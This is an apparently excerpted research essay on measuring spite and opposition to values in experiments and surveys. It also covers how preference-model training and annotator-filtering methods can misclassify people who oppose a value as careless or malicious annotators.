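Some people punish strangers for being generous. In a public-goods game, players contribute to a shared fund and may then pay to punish each other. Some punish those who contributed most. Watson and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter as evidence that how much of this *antisocial punishment* occurs varies between cultures. But the motive is often unclear. Karakostas and colleagues left out games with a single stage of punishment partly because a player might punish an average contributor hoping to get more from them later.

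Ernst Fehr, Karla Hoff and Mayuresh Kshetramade ruled out that motive with a one-round trust game in the northern Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. A large majority of participants still punished partners who had cooperated. The punishment lowered both payoffs and increased inequality, so a dislike of inequality can't explain it either. Bauer and colleagues cite the work as evidence that spite can reduce cooperation even when selfish people would have reason to cooperate.

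### Rates by design

The partners were anonymous in all the experiments below. Some rates count people and others count decisions, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Experiment | Participants | Cost of destroying 1 unit | Could the other person do harm too? | Share harming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zizzo and Oswald | 116 | 0.02 to 0.25 | Yes | 62.5% of people |
| Abbink and Sadrieh | 40 | 0 | Yes, repeatedly | Open 8.5%, hidden 39.4% of decisions |
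| Kimbrough and Reiss | 48 | 0 | Yes, without being identified | 34% of choices |
| Bauer and colleagues, students | 795 | Small | Yes | Alone 4%, under group cover 13% of people |
| Staněk and colleagues | 300 | 0 | In some decisions | 1.7% of people in every situation |
| Mill and Morgan | 3,535 | 0 to 0.67 | Yes, but only one decision counted | Own side 41%, other side 47% of people |
| Abbink and colleagues | 159 decision makers | 0.2 | No | About 25% of decisions |
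| Watson and colleagues | 346 | 0.33 | No | 8.4% of people |

Karakostas and colleagues found that people destroyed money in about 30% of cases across the pooled studies, which had 24,086 participants in 38 countries. This is an average over very different games, not an estimate of how many people are spiteful. The rate was 60% in games where players take turns stealing from each other and 14% in games where they can punish each other repeatedly. In the 51 money-burning and joy-of-destruction studies examined more closely, participants did harm less often when it cost them something and more often when the victim was an outsider.

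Watson and colleagues suspect that the published rates are too high because studies that find no spite are less likely to appear in print. Karakostas and colleagues looked for this bias and found none. If anything, they found the opposite bias.

To show that someone puts a negative weight on a stranger's payoff, an experiment should make participants pay to do harm, prevent retaliation and offer a kind alternative. It should also include cases where the stranger is no richer than the participant, to separate general spite from envy. Watson and colleagues' game met the first three conditions, but each participant made only one decision, so it can't show whether the same person would do harm again.

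### Whether the same people keep doing harm

Kimbrough and Reiss gave students repeated chances to harm others in auctions and classified 73.3% of them as consistent. Their test was weak because it could detect only a rising or falling trend across the auctions, so a student who switched at random between no harm and the maximum would usually pass. More convincing evidence of consistency is that, of the 45 students who had any chance to do harm, five did the maximum every time and six never did any. Ten of the 12 students whose behaviour changed became more spiteful, perhaps because they had learned how the auction worked.

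When the situation varies, few people do harm every time. Abbink, Masclet and van Veelen gave most of their decision makers 14 choices with different starting payoffs. Between a quarter and two-fifths never chose the harmful outcome, depending on the wording, and nobody chose it every time. The students in Staněk and colleagues' experiment also changed their actions with the situation, but nearly all followed a recognizable rule. People may be more consistent in their rule for when to do harm than in whether they do it.

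All these choices were made in a single session. Mill and Morgan found similar rates of spite in five rounds over four years, but they compared groups of voters, so their results don't show that the same individuals stayed spiteful. The best evidence on individuals is still the allocation experiment in Zurich, where which people belonged to the behindness-averse type changed considerably within three months.

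## Surveys that let people say they oppose a value

A person who destroys a stranger's money may be spiteful, afraid of retaliation or just curious. Psychologists can avoid some of this guesswork by asking people what they value, and one of their best-known questionnaires lets them say they oppose a value. Its successors left that option out, and the usual way of processing the results hides such answers.

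### The −1 answer in the Schwartz Value Survey

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz built the Schwartz Value Survey to compare values across cultures. *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) describes a core list of 56 values, including wealth, equality, obedience and an exciting life. Respondents rate each one as a guiding principle in their lives. A 7 means "of supreme importance", a 3 "important", a 0 "not important" and a −1 "opposed to my values". The scale therefore separates indifference from opposition, a distinction that a model with non-negative weights can't represent.

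Schwartz preferred ratings to rankings partly because a ranking always puts some value last, whether or not the person rejects it. He also expected people in some cultures to reject goals that people in others find desirable.

Before rating a list of values, respondents read it and pick the value that matters most to them and the one they most oppose, which they rate −1. If they oppose none, they pick the least important one instead. This makes opposition easy to report but may lead some people to look for something to oppose.

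By 1994 the survey had reached 25,863 people in 44 countries, mostly in samples of teachers and students, but there seem to be no published figures for how often people answer −1, for which values or in which countries. The best hint is that the scale has more positive points than negative ones, because respondents used the positive side more in pretests (Schwartz, 2021, *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*). So −1 is probably uncommon, but it could make up 1% of answers or 10%.

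Even if we knew the exact rate of −1 answers, we couldn't tell how many people a sign constraint excludes. Suppose 1% of answers are −1. If each opponent rejects just one of the 56 values, 56% of respondents oppose a value. If every answer independently has a 1% chance of being −1, the share is 43%. If the −1 answers come from a few people who each reject many values, the share could be very small.

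Schwartz is best known for finding that values form a circle, with conflicting ones such as tradition and stimulation on opposite sides. The circle doesn't show whether people oppose a value, because he derived it from correlations between ratings. Someone who rates tradition 7 and an exciting life 2 contributes to the pattern without opposing either.

Averaging can also hide opposition. Researchers usually combine the 56 ratings into ten broader values, including power. Someone who rates social power −1, authority 3 and wealth 4 gets an average of 2 for power, which looks like mild support for all three. Even the raw answers don't show how strongly a person opposes something, because the scale has seven degrees of importance but only one of opposition.

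### What the portrait questionnaire leaves out

Schwartz later developed the *Portrait Values Questionnaire*, in which each item briefly describes a person, for example someone for whom having a good time is important. Respondents rate how similar the person is to them, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me", so they don't have to think about their values in the abstract. As the German research institute GESIS explains, researchers infer people's values from the portraits they see as similar to themselves.

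The 21-item version of the new format, which the European Social Survey uses, takes most people two to five minutes, compared with 10 to 20 for the original survey. It also suits respondents as young as 13 and works well online, where the original is awkward because people have to read whole lists before they start rating.

However, the questionnaire has no answer that lets respondents say they oppose a value. One of Schwartz's portraits describes a woman who thinks it important never to annoy anyone. A respondent who rarely thinks about annoying people could answer "not like me at all", and so could a satirist who considers annoying people part of the job. The lowest answer works like a weight of zero under a sign constraint, and no later analysis of that item can tell the two people apart. Adding a portrait of someone who thinks it important to annoy people would separate them, as a reversed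 copy of a value does in a preference model, but it would also make the questionnaire longer.

Asking people to pick the most and least important values also doesn't show whether they oppose any of them. In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, people saw 21 sets of five values and picked the most and least important value in each. Someone who cares about every value must still make 21 "least important" choices, so they may support even a value they pick as least important every time it appears.

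### Negative numbers without opposition

People differ in how freely they give high ratings, and most rate nearly everything on a list of values as at least somewhat important. Schwartz therefore recommends *centring*, which means subtracting a person's average rating from each of their ratings. *Using Personal Values to Understand the Motivational Basis of Amity Goal Orientation* adds a theoretical reason. Most situations involve several values at once, so the relevant measure is how a person ranks those values against each other. For example, obeying a boss's unreasonable request serves conformity and security, while refusing serves self-direction.

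Suppose Ana and Ben each rate four values. Ana's average is 5 and Ben's is 1.

| Value | Ana's rating | Ben's rating | Either person's rating, centred | Either person's weight after softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 7 | 3 | +2 | 0.70 |
| Freedom | 6 | 2 | +1 | 0.26 |
| Wealth | 4 | 0 | −1 | 0.03 |
| Social power | 3 | −1 | −2 | 0.01 |

Ana calls social power important and Ben opposes it, but both get −2 after centring. A negative centred rating means only that the person rated the value below their own average. Anyone who doesn't give every value the same rating has at least one negative centred rating, so treating these ratings as opposition would classify almost everyone as opposing some value.

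Rescaling the raw ratings to fit the simplex constraint causes the opposite error. Dividing Ben's ratings by their total of 4 would leave −0.25 on social power, which the constraint forbids. If we first raise the −1 to 0, his weights become 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0, and he seems as indifferent to power as he is to wealth. If we add 1 to every rating before dividing, power gets a weight of 0 and wealth gets 0.125, which turns his indifference to wealth into mild support. Softmax gives Ana and Ben identical weights, all positive, because each of Ana's ratings is 4 higher than Ben's. This multiplies all her exponentials by the same factor, which cancels in the division.

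Centring does no harm in some choices. Suppose we use ratings as value weights, which is a strong assumption, and let d₁, d₂ and so on be the differences between two options' value scores. Subtracting a person's average m from every weight changes the difference in reward by

−m(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ)

This is zero if one option gains as much on some values as it loses on others, as in a pure trade-off. But if two jobs differ only in that one brings more social power, the raw ratings predict that Ana takes the powerful job and Ben doesn't, while the centred ratings predict that both turn it down. Finding people who oppose a value therefore requires the raw ratings. Schwartz's manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), distinguishes analyses that should use centring from those that shouldn't.

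### Scales for spite and the wish for chaos

Other questionnaires measure hostile motives directly. Marcus, Zeigler-Hill and colleagues tested 31 statements on 946 college students and kept the 17 that worked best as their Spitefulness Scale (*The Psychology of Spite and the Measurement of Spitefulness*, 2014). They then checked the scale on 297 adults recruited online through Amazon, according to The Daily Evergreen's *Campus research measures spite*.

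One statement, which appears in The Week's *Psychologists are finally taking a long, hard look at spite*, is about taking a punch so that someone the respondent dislikes receives two. If a punch is equally bad for both people, agreeing implies a weight below −0.5 on the other person's welfare, as in the case of paying to destroy money. But this weight applies to a disliked person, not to strangers in general. Another statement is about preferring that nobody in a class get extra credit if others would get more. This is closer to envy, because the respondent gives up a gain to avoid falling behind. A high total score can therefore come from motives that Kerschbamer's test separates. Marcus and colleagues designed the scale to measure differences between individuals, not to estimate how many people are spiteful.

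The *Need for Chaos* scale lets people say they oppose social order. *The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors* (Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux, 2023) defines this need as a wish for a new beginning through the destruction of established structures. Respondents rate seven statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), including "I think society should be burned to the ground" and one about sometimes wanting to destroy beautiful things. In the first of eight surveys, 1,004 American adults scored an average of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2 on the original 7-point scale. Most people clearly disagreed, but a minority agreed with many of the statements.

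*Some people just want to watch the world burn* (Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues, 2021) grouped 12,250 people in four countries with others who gave similar survey answers.

| Country | High chaos | Rebuilders | Medium chaos | Low chaos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3% | 13% | 15% | 70% |
| United States | 5% | 10% | 17% | 69% |
| Australia | 8% | 11% | 21% | 60% |
| Canada | 10% | 8% | 16% | 66% |

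The high-chaos group averaged about 6 on every statement. The "rebuilders" firmly rejected destroying beautiful things but were more open to tearing down institutions and starting again. Arceneaux and colleagues combine these two groups and conclude that 15% to 19% of people crave chaos to some degree. That seems too strong, because the rebuilders averaged between 3.9 and 4.4 on the statements about burning or tearing things down, where 4 is neutral. Their position also looks more like support for a different order than a negative weight on order.

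### Careless and joking answers

Careless answers especially distort estimates of rare opinions. Suppose 2% of people truly agree with a hostile statement and 5% of respondents click at random. On a seven-point scale, random clicking produces one of the three "agree" answers 43% of the time, so about 4% of respondents appear to agree, and roughly half of those clicked at random. Tyler, Grimmer and Westwood (2024), in *A Statistical Framework to Engage the Problem of Disengaged Survey Respondents*, warn that such respondents inflate estimates of fringe views, including support for political violence. Counting −1 answers on the Schwartz survey would have the same problem, since someone clicking at random through 56 nine-point ratings would almost certainly choose −1 at least once. Careless answers also affect the comparisons that developers use to train AI models.

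The medium-chaos group shows that this is a real concern. Its members answered near the midpoint on every statement and tended to do the same on other scales. In the United States and Britain, they also tended to admit that they don't take surveys seriously. Arceneaux and colleagues mostly set this group aside.

The high-chaos group may also include careless respondents, because agreeing with any of the seven statements raises the score, and someone who agrees with everything gets a high one. The differences between countries are also uncertain. The polling company YouGov ran the American and British surveys, while a different company ran the Canadian and Australian ones, where the high-chaos shares were larger. Some of the gap could come from differences between the companies' respondents rather than between the countries.

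To counter automatic agreement, Petersen and colleagues added two statements in favour of order, which a chaos-seeker should reject. The distribution of scores hardly changed. But Bertrams and Krispenz (2026), in *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German*, found that the two statements were only weakly related to the other seven and probably measure something else. A person can dislike law-and-order slogans without wanting destruction, so the added statements are a poor check on automatic agreement.

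Bertrams and Krispenz also found less support for chaos than the American survey did. Among 817 German speakers, the averages on the seven original statements ranged from 1.4 to 1.8, and "strongly disagree" was the most common answer to each. They removed five people who failed an attention check and three who admitted they hadn't taken part seriously. Such checks help, but they don't catch everyone. *Survey quality and acquiescence bias* describes two attempts to replicate an earlier finding about people who agree with survey statements regardless of content. The finding replicated on the original survey platform but not on a better one, even though attention checks were already in use.

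### From stated opposition to choices

People who give one hostile answer tend to give others. In the United States, the high-chaos group rated their chance of joining an illegal protest 2.8 points higher on an 11-point scale than comparable people in the low-chaos group. In Britain the difference was 0.9 points, but the British medium-chaos group, which included unserious respondents, was also 0.9 points above the low-chaos group. So at least part of the link could come from people answering both questions carelessly. The answers also don't show whether anyone went on to protest.

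In a British experiment with 113 people, scores on the Spitefulness Scale helped predict who spent money in a joy-of-destruction game. But participants filled in the scale after playing, so some may have described themselves in a way that matched what they had just done.

In *Mindset to gain?*, Fitz, Stecula and colleagues (2025) tested whether people who want chaos choose riskier policies. In the first of two studies, 2,704 Americans imagined that a deal on the national debt would affect six million jobs. They could save two million jobs for certain, or take a one-third chance of saving all six million and otherwise save none. Half of them read the same outcomes described as jobs lost. People with a low need for chaos tended to play safe when they read about jobs saved and to gamble when they read about jobs lost. People with a high need for chaos did the reverse. A second study of 3,002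 people found the same pattern.

A fixed negative weight can't explain this result. Both options save two million jobs on average, so any fixed weight on the number of jobs, positive or negative, scores them equally. A general taste for upheaval can't explain it either, because it would favour the gamble under both wordings. Fitz and colleagues conclude that we can't predict people's decisions from their expressed feelings alone. The choices were also hypothetical, so the studies don't show what these people would do with real jobs at stake.

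The Schwartz survey is similarly limited because it deliberately leaves out context. Schwartz accepts that people's priorities in a particular situation may differ from their general ones. Someone who rates obedience −1 as a principle for life may still want a chatbot to follow instructions exactly. A −1 is good evidence that the person rejects the value as they understand it, but it doesn't measure what they would give up to have less of it in a particular choice.

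Stated ratings are most useful when combined with choices. If a model fits a weight near zero on length, one question with separate answers for "don't care" and "want less" could suggest which the user means, and a few more comparisons could confirm it. Ratings can also reveal a mistaken grounding. The train traveller who likes to change halfway for a coffee keeps choosing routes with low comfort scores, but would probably rate comfort as important. That mismatch would be a reason to correct how the model scores comfort before giving the traveller a negative weight on it.

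## Telling an opponent of a value from a careless or hostile annotator

Developers often train preference models on the judgments of *annotators*, people paid to compare or rate answers. An annotator who keeps picking the shorter of two equally accurate answers may dislike long ones, may have misread the instructions and be marking the worse answer each time, or may want to spoil the data. The recorded choices can be identical in all three cases, but a developer should keep them in the first case and reverse or discard them in the other two. Common methods for cleaning such data favor the majority's choices, so they can misclassify people who oppose a value as careless or hostile annotators.

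### Why choices alone cannot settle the sign

Choice probabilities in the Bradley–Terry model depend only on the rationality parameter β times the difference in rewards. If d₁, d₂ and so on are the differences in value scores, reversing the sign of β and of every weight changes nothing:

(−β) × (−w₁d₁ − w₂d₂ − …) = β × (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)

A negative β describes someone who tends to pick the option they like less. If answers differ only in length, a person who dislikes length and picks what they like makes the same choices as a person who likes length and picks what they dislike, so more comparisons can't tell them apart. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that rankings of three or more answers can reveal hidden groups of annotators that paired choices can't. But the standard ranking formula also depends only on β times the rewards, so rankings don't resolve this ambiguity.

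Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, the rule that turns a reward into behaviour. The reversed planner, −p, does with any reward what p would do with its opposite, so −p(R) = p(−R). Applying it to the reversed reward gives

−p(−R) = p(R)

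The two descriptions therefore predict the same behaviour in every situation. Simplicity gives little reason to prefer one over the other, because adding two minus signs hardly makes a description longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring what people want requires *normative assumptions*, such as how rational people are, which observation alone can't supply.

Every preference model relies on some such assumption. If an annotator keeps picking the shorter answer in pairs that differ only in length, whether we conclude that they oppose length or are careless or hostile depends on the assumption the modeller chose.

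| Assumption | What the model concludes |
|---|---|
| β is positive and weights may have either sign | The annotator wants shorter answers |
| β and the weights are never negative | The annotator is indifferent to length or careless |
| Weights are never negative but β may be | The annotator wants longer answers and picks wrongly |
| Everyone shares one reward and most annotators are reliable | The annotator is unreliable, and the choices need reversing |

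A milder assumption is that hardly anyone prefers inaccurate answers. Suppose someone's choices fit weights of 0.5 on accuracy and −0.5 on length. The same choices also fit a person who wants long, inaccurate answers but keeps picking the ones they don't want. If we rule that out, β must be positive, and the negative weight on length means the person prefers shorter answers. This inference only works if some of the pairs differ in accuracy.

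The assumption doesn't help with an annotator who understands a value in the opposite way from how the developer scores it, like the train traveller who finds changing trains comfortable.

### How crowdsourcing models reverse a vote

Researchers who collect labels from large groups of online workers usually make the last assumption in the table. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, introduced GLAD, a model that estimates the true label of each image together with the skill of each annotator. If a is the annotator's skill and b is how easy the image is, then

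P(correct label) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ab))

In GLAD, Whitehill and colleagues' model, an annotator with negative skill can tell the two labels apart but gives the wrong one, "either maliciously or because of a consistent misunderstanding". They start from a normal distribution of skill with a mean and standard deviation of 1, which implies that about 16% of annotators have negative skill. When the task was to tell genuine smiles from social ones in 160 photographs, GLAD agreed with certified experts on 78% of images, compared with 72% for a majority vote. When they added simulated annotators who tended to give the opposite label, GLAD flipped those labels automatically.

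Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, brought the idea to comparisons with a model called Crowd-BT. If q is the Bradley–Terry probability that A is truly better than B, an annotator with reliability η picks A with probability

ηq + (1 − η)(1 − q)

At η = 1 this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. At η = 0.5 the annotator's choices have no influence, and at η = 0 they count as votes for the other option. Both models suit questions with a right answer, such as which of two texts is harder to read.

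The problem arises when annotators are judging a matter of taste. Suppose three annotators pick the longer answer 90% of the time and a fourth picks the shorter one 90% of the time. A model of this kind first treats all four as reliable and infers that longer answers are better. Because the fourth annotator usually disagrees with that result, the model then lowers that person's estimated reliability to about 0.1 and recalculates.

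Now take a new pair in which the first three annotators pick the long answer and the fourth picks the short one. Each of the first three votes multiplies the odds that the long answer is better by 0.9/0.1, or 9. The fourth annotator, with a reliability of 0.1, picks the short answer 90% of the time when the long one is better and 10% of the time when the short one is better, so the fourth vote also multiplies the odds by 9.

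| Treatment of the fourth annotator's vote | Odds that the long answer is better |
|---|---|
| Counted as cast | 81 to 1 |
| Ignored | 729 to 1 |
| Reversed | 6,561 to 1 |

The more consistently this person votes for short answers, the more they help long ones, so clicking at random would do their own side less harm. If six people in ten liked long answers and four disliked them, the model would count all ten as votes for long answers.

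Real comparisons rarely depend on length alone. If accuracy decides half the pairs and length the other half, an annotator who likes accuracy but dislikes length agrees with the majority about half the time. Their single reliability number is then near 0.5, so all their labels, including their sound judgments of accuracy, get almost no weight in the model, just as a random clicker's would.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, apply signed reliability to reinforcement learning, where several simulated experts judge a robot's movements. Their method learns one reward shared by all the experts and a trust value between −1 and 1 for each expert. They resolve the sign ambiguity by starting with a reward of zero and equal trust in every expert, so the first update works much like a majority vote.

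The method learned the correct direction in all 200 runs with three reliable experts and one who reversed every preference, but never with one reliable expert and three reversed ones. In tests with ten experts, it succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones. The method is useful for teaching a robot to open a door, because the experts share a goal. But if people disagree about length, the experts these results call reliable are simply those in the majority.

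### Filtering by agreement

A developer can also remove unusual votes before fitting any weights, instead of reversing them. Filtering for HelpSteer2, the dataset behind the NVIDIA scoring formulas described earlier, excluded about half of all annotations. Wang and colleagues hired about 1,000 annotators through a contractor. Three people rated each answer, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. Wang and colleagues then kept only the three annotations that agreed most. The contractor removed annotations from people it considered "untrusted" or who consistently had low agreement with others. Finally, Wang and colleagues dropped pairs of answers whose helpfulness ratings still differed by more than 2 points, about 10% of the samples.

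Suppose the first three annotators rate a long answer 4, 3 and 1 for helpfulness, and two extra annotators rate it 4 and 1. The three ratings that agree most are 4, 4 and 3, which average 3.7, while all five average 2.6. If the two people who gave it 1 dislike long answers, keeping only those three ratings removes their view from the data, and a signed model fitted afterwards can't recover it.

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For helpfulness, it rose from 0.47 to 0.79. Some of the increase probably reflects better ratings, since the researchers also clarified the instructions, but removing ratings that disagree raises agreement automatically. They allowed differences of up to 2 points because they recognized that some disagreement reflects individual preferences. It is unknown how many of the excluded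 ratings came from people who opposed a value. As *Whose Gold?* (2026) points out, the released dataset contains only combined scores and doesn't identify annotators.

Finding out whom such filters remove requires data in which the bad annotators are already known. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, considered 22 datasets and found only two suitable. In one, 123 people judged whether chatbot conversations were harmful, and separate quality checks had marked 19 as spammers. In the other, 207 online workers answered questions about their working lives, and 40 were spammers. Fleisig and colleagues ranked the annotators with three common filters, removed those who scored lowest and checked who they were.

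The filters often removed people who disagreed instead of spammers. On the workers' survey, no filter classified annotators more accurately than keeping everyone. On the harm data, two filters helped slightly, but only when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing less than 5%. Most spammers varied their answers about as much as everyone else, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer every time. Someone who answers "No" to everything agrees with the majority whenever "No" is the usual answer, so an agreement filter may keep that person and remove a careful dissenter.

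A strong negative correlation with the majority is evidence of attention, because random clicking produces a correlation near zero. To pick the less popular answer consistently, an annotator has to read both answers, or at least notice which is shorter. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) nevertheless suggests treating either no correlation or a negative one as a possible sign of spam.

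Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, try to keep dissent while removing spam. Their model assumes that each group of annotators, such as an age group, has its own correct label for every item, and counts only departures from that label as errors. They tested it on 150 simulated annotators, 20% of whom belonged to a minority group. The model's estimates of each annotator's competence correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE. MACE is an older model that assumes one correct label for everyone, and was among the filters Fleisig and colleagues tested.

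However, the simulated spammers answered at random, and Fleisig and colleagues rarely found spammers of that kind in real data. The model also requires predefined groups, but a preference for short answers may not follow age or any other recorded trait. A lone dissenter within a group still looks like a spammer.

### Questions that separate the cases

Adding a few questions to the task gives better evidence. The table compares the responses expected from annotators who mostly pick the shorter answer with those expected from two kinds of careless annotator.

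| Annotator | Can say which answer is longer | Picks the more accurate answer | Repeats a choice when the order is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes length | Yes | Usually | Usually |
| Likes length but marks the worse answer by mistake | Yes | Rarely | Usually |
| Clicks at random | Half the time | Half the time | Half the time |
| Always clicks on the left | Half the time | Half the time | Never |
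| Sabotages every choice | If they want to | Rarely | Usually |
| Sabotages only choices about length | If they want to | Usually | Usually |

Check questions need an answer that doesn't depend on taste. When no expert is available, Chen and colleagues suggest treating a pair as having a known answer if more than ten annotators judged it and at least 90% agreed. But if only 5% of annotators dislike length, some of these pairs will test whether a person shares the majority's taste. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models an annotator's commitment on a scale from 0, for random answers, to 1, for ideal ones, so it can't represent someone who reliably prefers the opposite.

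Factual questions can also reveal that an annotator understands a value differently. Political scientists ask survey respondents to place both themselves and well-known parties on a scale. *Collected Notes on Aldrich-Mckelevey Scaling* (2023) describes *Aldrich–McKelvey scaling*, which uses the party placements to correct for differences in how respondents read the scale. The separate comparisons of comfort described earlier could similarly correct for differences in how train travellers understand comfort.

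An annotator who reverses every value, including accuracy, has probably misread the task or wants to spoil the data, while one who reverses only length is more likely to have different taste. A single reliability score per annotator can't distinguish the two. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on emotions, estimates each annotator's reliability separately for each dimension of emotion. Similar estimates for each value would show where an annotator departs from the majority.

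**Repeated questions** mainly detect carelessness. A person who picks the shorter answer 82% of the time makes the same choice twice in about 70% of repeated pairs (0.82² + 0.18²), while a random clicker does so in 50%. Someone with a weaker preference, who picks the shorter answer 57% of the time, does so in only 51%, so inconsistent answers can come from a mild preference as well as from inattention. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat their comparisons after three days, and left out choices they had first marked as only "slightly better" when testing models because those choices were too inconsistent.

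People can also be self-consistent while disagreeing with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again in reverse order, their ratings never moved by more than one point. Yet agreement between annotators on similarity of meaning was only 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An agreement filter would have treated much of this stable difference as noise.

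Removing inconsistent annotators can also change whose views the data represents. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated the same or similar content more than once. In PRISM, one person gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 points. In a second dataset, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, the less consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The link between consistency and higher ratings may be partly an effect of the scale, since someone who rates everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Either way, the filter shifted the data towards people who see more harm. Ghafouri and colleagues also warn that consistency checks can't detect someone who consistently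 interprets the criteria differently.

When an annotator picks the shorter answer, a stated reason such as "too long to read on my phone" supports the choice, while "covers more of the topic" suggests that they marked the wrong one. VariErrNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, uses reasons in this way. Four annotators gave a reason for each of their labels, and in a second round judged whether each reason, including their own, supported its label (*Fine-Grained Perspectives*, 2026). This separates errors from reasonable disagreement but takes much more work. *EVADE* (2025) examines whether language models could write and check the reasons instead.

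But people can give convincing reasons for choices they never made. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two chatbot answers and explain why. In four trials per person, the explanation page secretly swapped in the answer they had rejected. Participants missed 91% of the swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. So a plausible reason given afterwards is weak evidence. Wu suggests having annotators state their criteria before they choose, which would also let a developer check whether their choices follow those criteria.

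These questions, even combined, can't expose a patient saboteur who reverses only their preference about length, because that person can answer them all as a sincere opponent would. Changing what the annotator stands to gain may work better. If people choose answers for an assistant that only they will use, a saboteur's lies affect nobody else, so there is little reason to lie. That protection disappears when a developer pools everyone's choices into one model. In that case, the developer may also have moral reasons to discount a preference that passes every test.

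## Effects on fairness and safety, and whether hostile preferences should count

A developer who has confirmed that a user opposes a value still has to decide whether the system should act on that opposition. Ignoring it can leave the user badly served while average accuracy hardly changes. Following it can be dangerous if the value is honesty or other people's safety. Under a sign constraint the developer never makes this decision, because the model represents opponents as indifferent to the value, whether or not following their preferences would be dangerous.

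### How an average hides the harm

Suppose 100 people choose between answers that differ only in length. Ninety support length and pick the longer answer 80% of the time. Ten oppose it and pick the shorter answer 80% of the time. A signed model that has learned each person's direction predicts 80% of the choices in both groups. A simplex model with a single basis reward has to give everyone the same reward, so it predicts the longer answer for all 100. Its overall accuracy is

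0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%

| Model | Supporters | Opponents | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed weights | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Non-negative weights that need not sum to one | 80% | 50% | 77% |
| The supporters' direction for everyone | 80% | 20% | 74% |

Average accuracy drops by 6 points, but accuracy for opponents drops by 60. With one opponent in 100 people, the average would drop by only 0.6 points, which most of the comparisons in earlier sections were too noisy to detect. Because of these errors, a chatbot that always gives the answer the shared model favours would give opponents the answer they prefer only 20% of the time.

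In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar case among eight simulated users from PersonalLLM, each of whom chose according to a different reward model. A majority vote matched one user's choices 93% of the time and another's only 33%. For the second user, a reward model trained on everyone's choices worked poorly, but training a separate model for each user worked well. The method with the best average accuracy, which learned shared and personal tastes together, was only partly successful for that user.

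A simplex model with all eight reward models as its bases could represent this minority user without a negative weight, by putting the user's whole weight on the right reward model. Protection from the majority comes from having a component that matches the user's preferences, and signed weights are one way to provide it.

Some datasets have no such minority. Among five people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, Dong and colleagues found that the majority vote matched each person's choices between 81% and 87% of the time. A developer can check for such a minority by reporting accuracy for the worst-served tenth of users, which would be 20% in the example above. Chance alone makes some users look badly served, so the developer needs a benchmark for comparison. If a model predicted everyone's choices with 80% accuracy and each user had 15 test choices, the lowest tenth would still average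 about 62%.

### Why worst-case training can miss opponents

Instead of maximizing an average, a developer can try to raise the result of whoever is worst off. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, do this with a system called MAESTRO. It trains one chatbot to follow weights that a user writes into the prompt, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. Alongside the chatbot, the program keeps a probability distribution over possible weights. After each round it shifts this distribution towards the weights that the chatbot serves worst, then trains the chatbot on weights drawn from it. If J is the list of the chatbot's average scores on the values, the goal is

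maximize over chatbots the minimum over distributions of the average of w · J

In tests that paired helpfulness with harmlessness and with humour, MAESTRO performed better on the worst-served weights than any competing method, and it needed less than half the computing time of any of them. However, the distribution covers only simplex weights, which cannot be negative. Lee, Cho and Park also drew their test weights from the simplex, so "worst-served" excludes anyone who wants less of a value.

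Improving the worst case inside the simplex can make things worse for people outside it. Suppose a chatbot gives everyone the same answers, which score 0.8 on accuracy and 0.4 on length. A weighted average is never below the smallest score, so the worst case in the simplex is 0.4, with all the weight on length. The developer can raise this to 0.8 by making the answers longer, but the result for a user with weights of 0.5 on accuracy and −0.5 on length then falls from 0.2 to 0.

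MAESTRO's chatbot adapts to each user, so this person could ask for weights of (1, 0). But they would only be asking it to ignore length.

Searching over every possible signed list would go too far the other way, because it would include imaginary people who want inaccurate answers. A chatbot that answers everyone alike could improve their result only by becoming less accurate, so it is better to look for the worst-off person among actual users. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) works with actual groups of users to decide how to divide a limited amount of feedback among them. The positive weights in its welfare formula apply to groups of people, so they don't restrict what anyone may want. A parameter, ρ, controls how much the formula favours the worst off. At ρ = 1, suitable group weights can meet any feasible set of minimum requirements with the smallest possible loss of average utility.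 When ρ is far enough below zero, the best allocation is the one that most helps the worst off.

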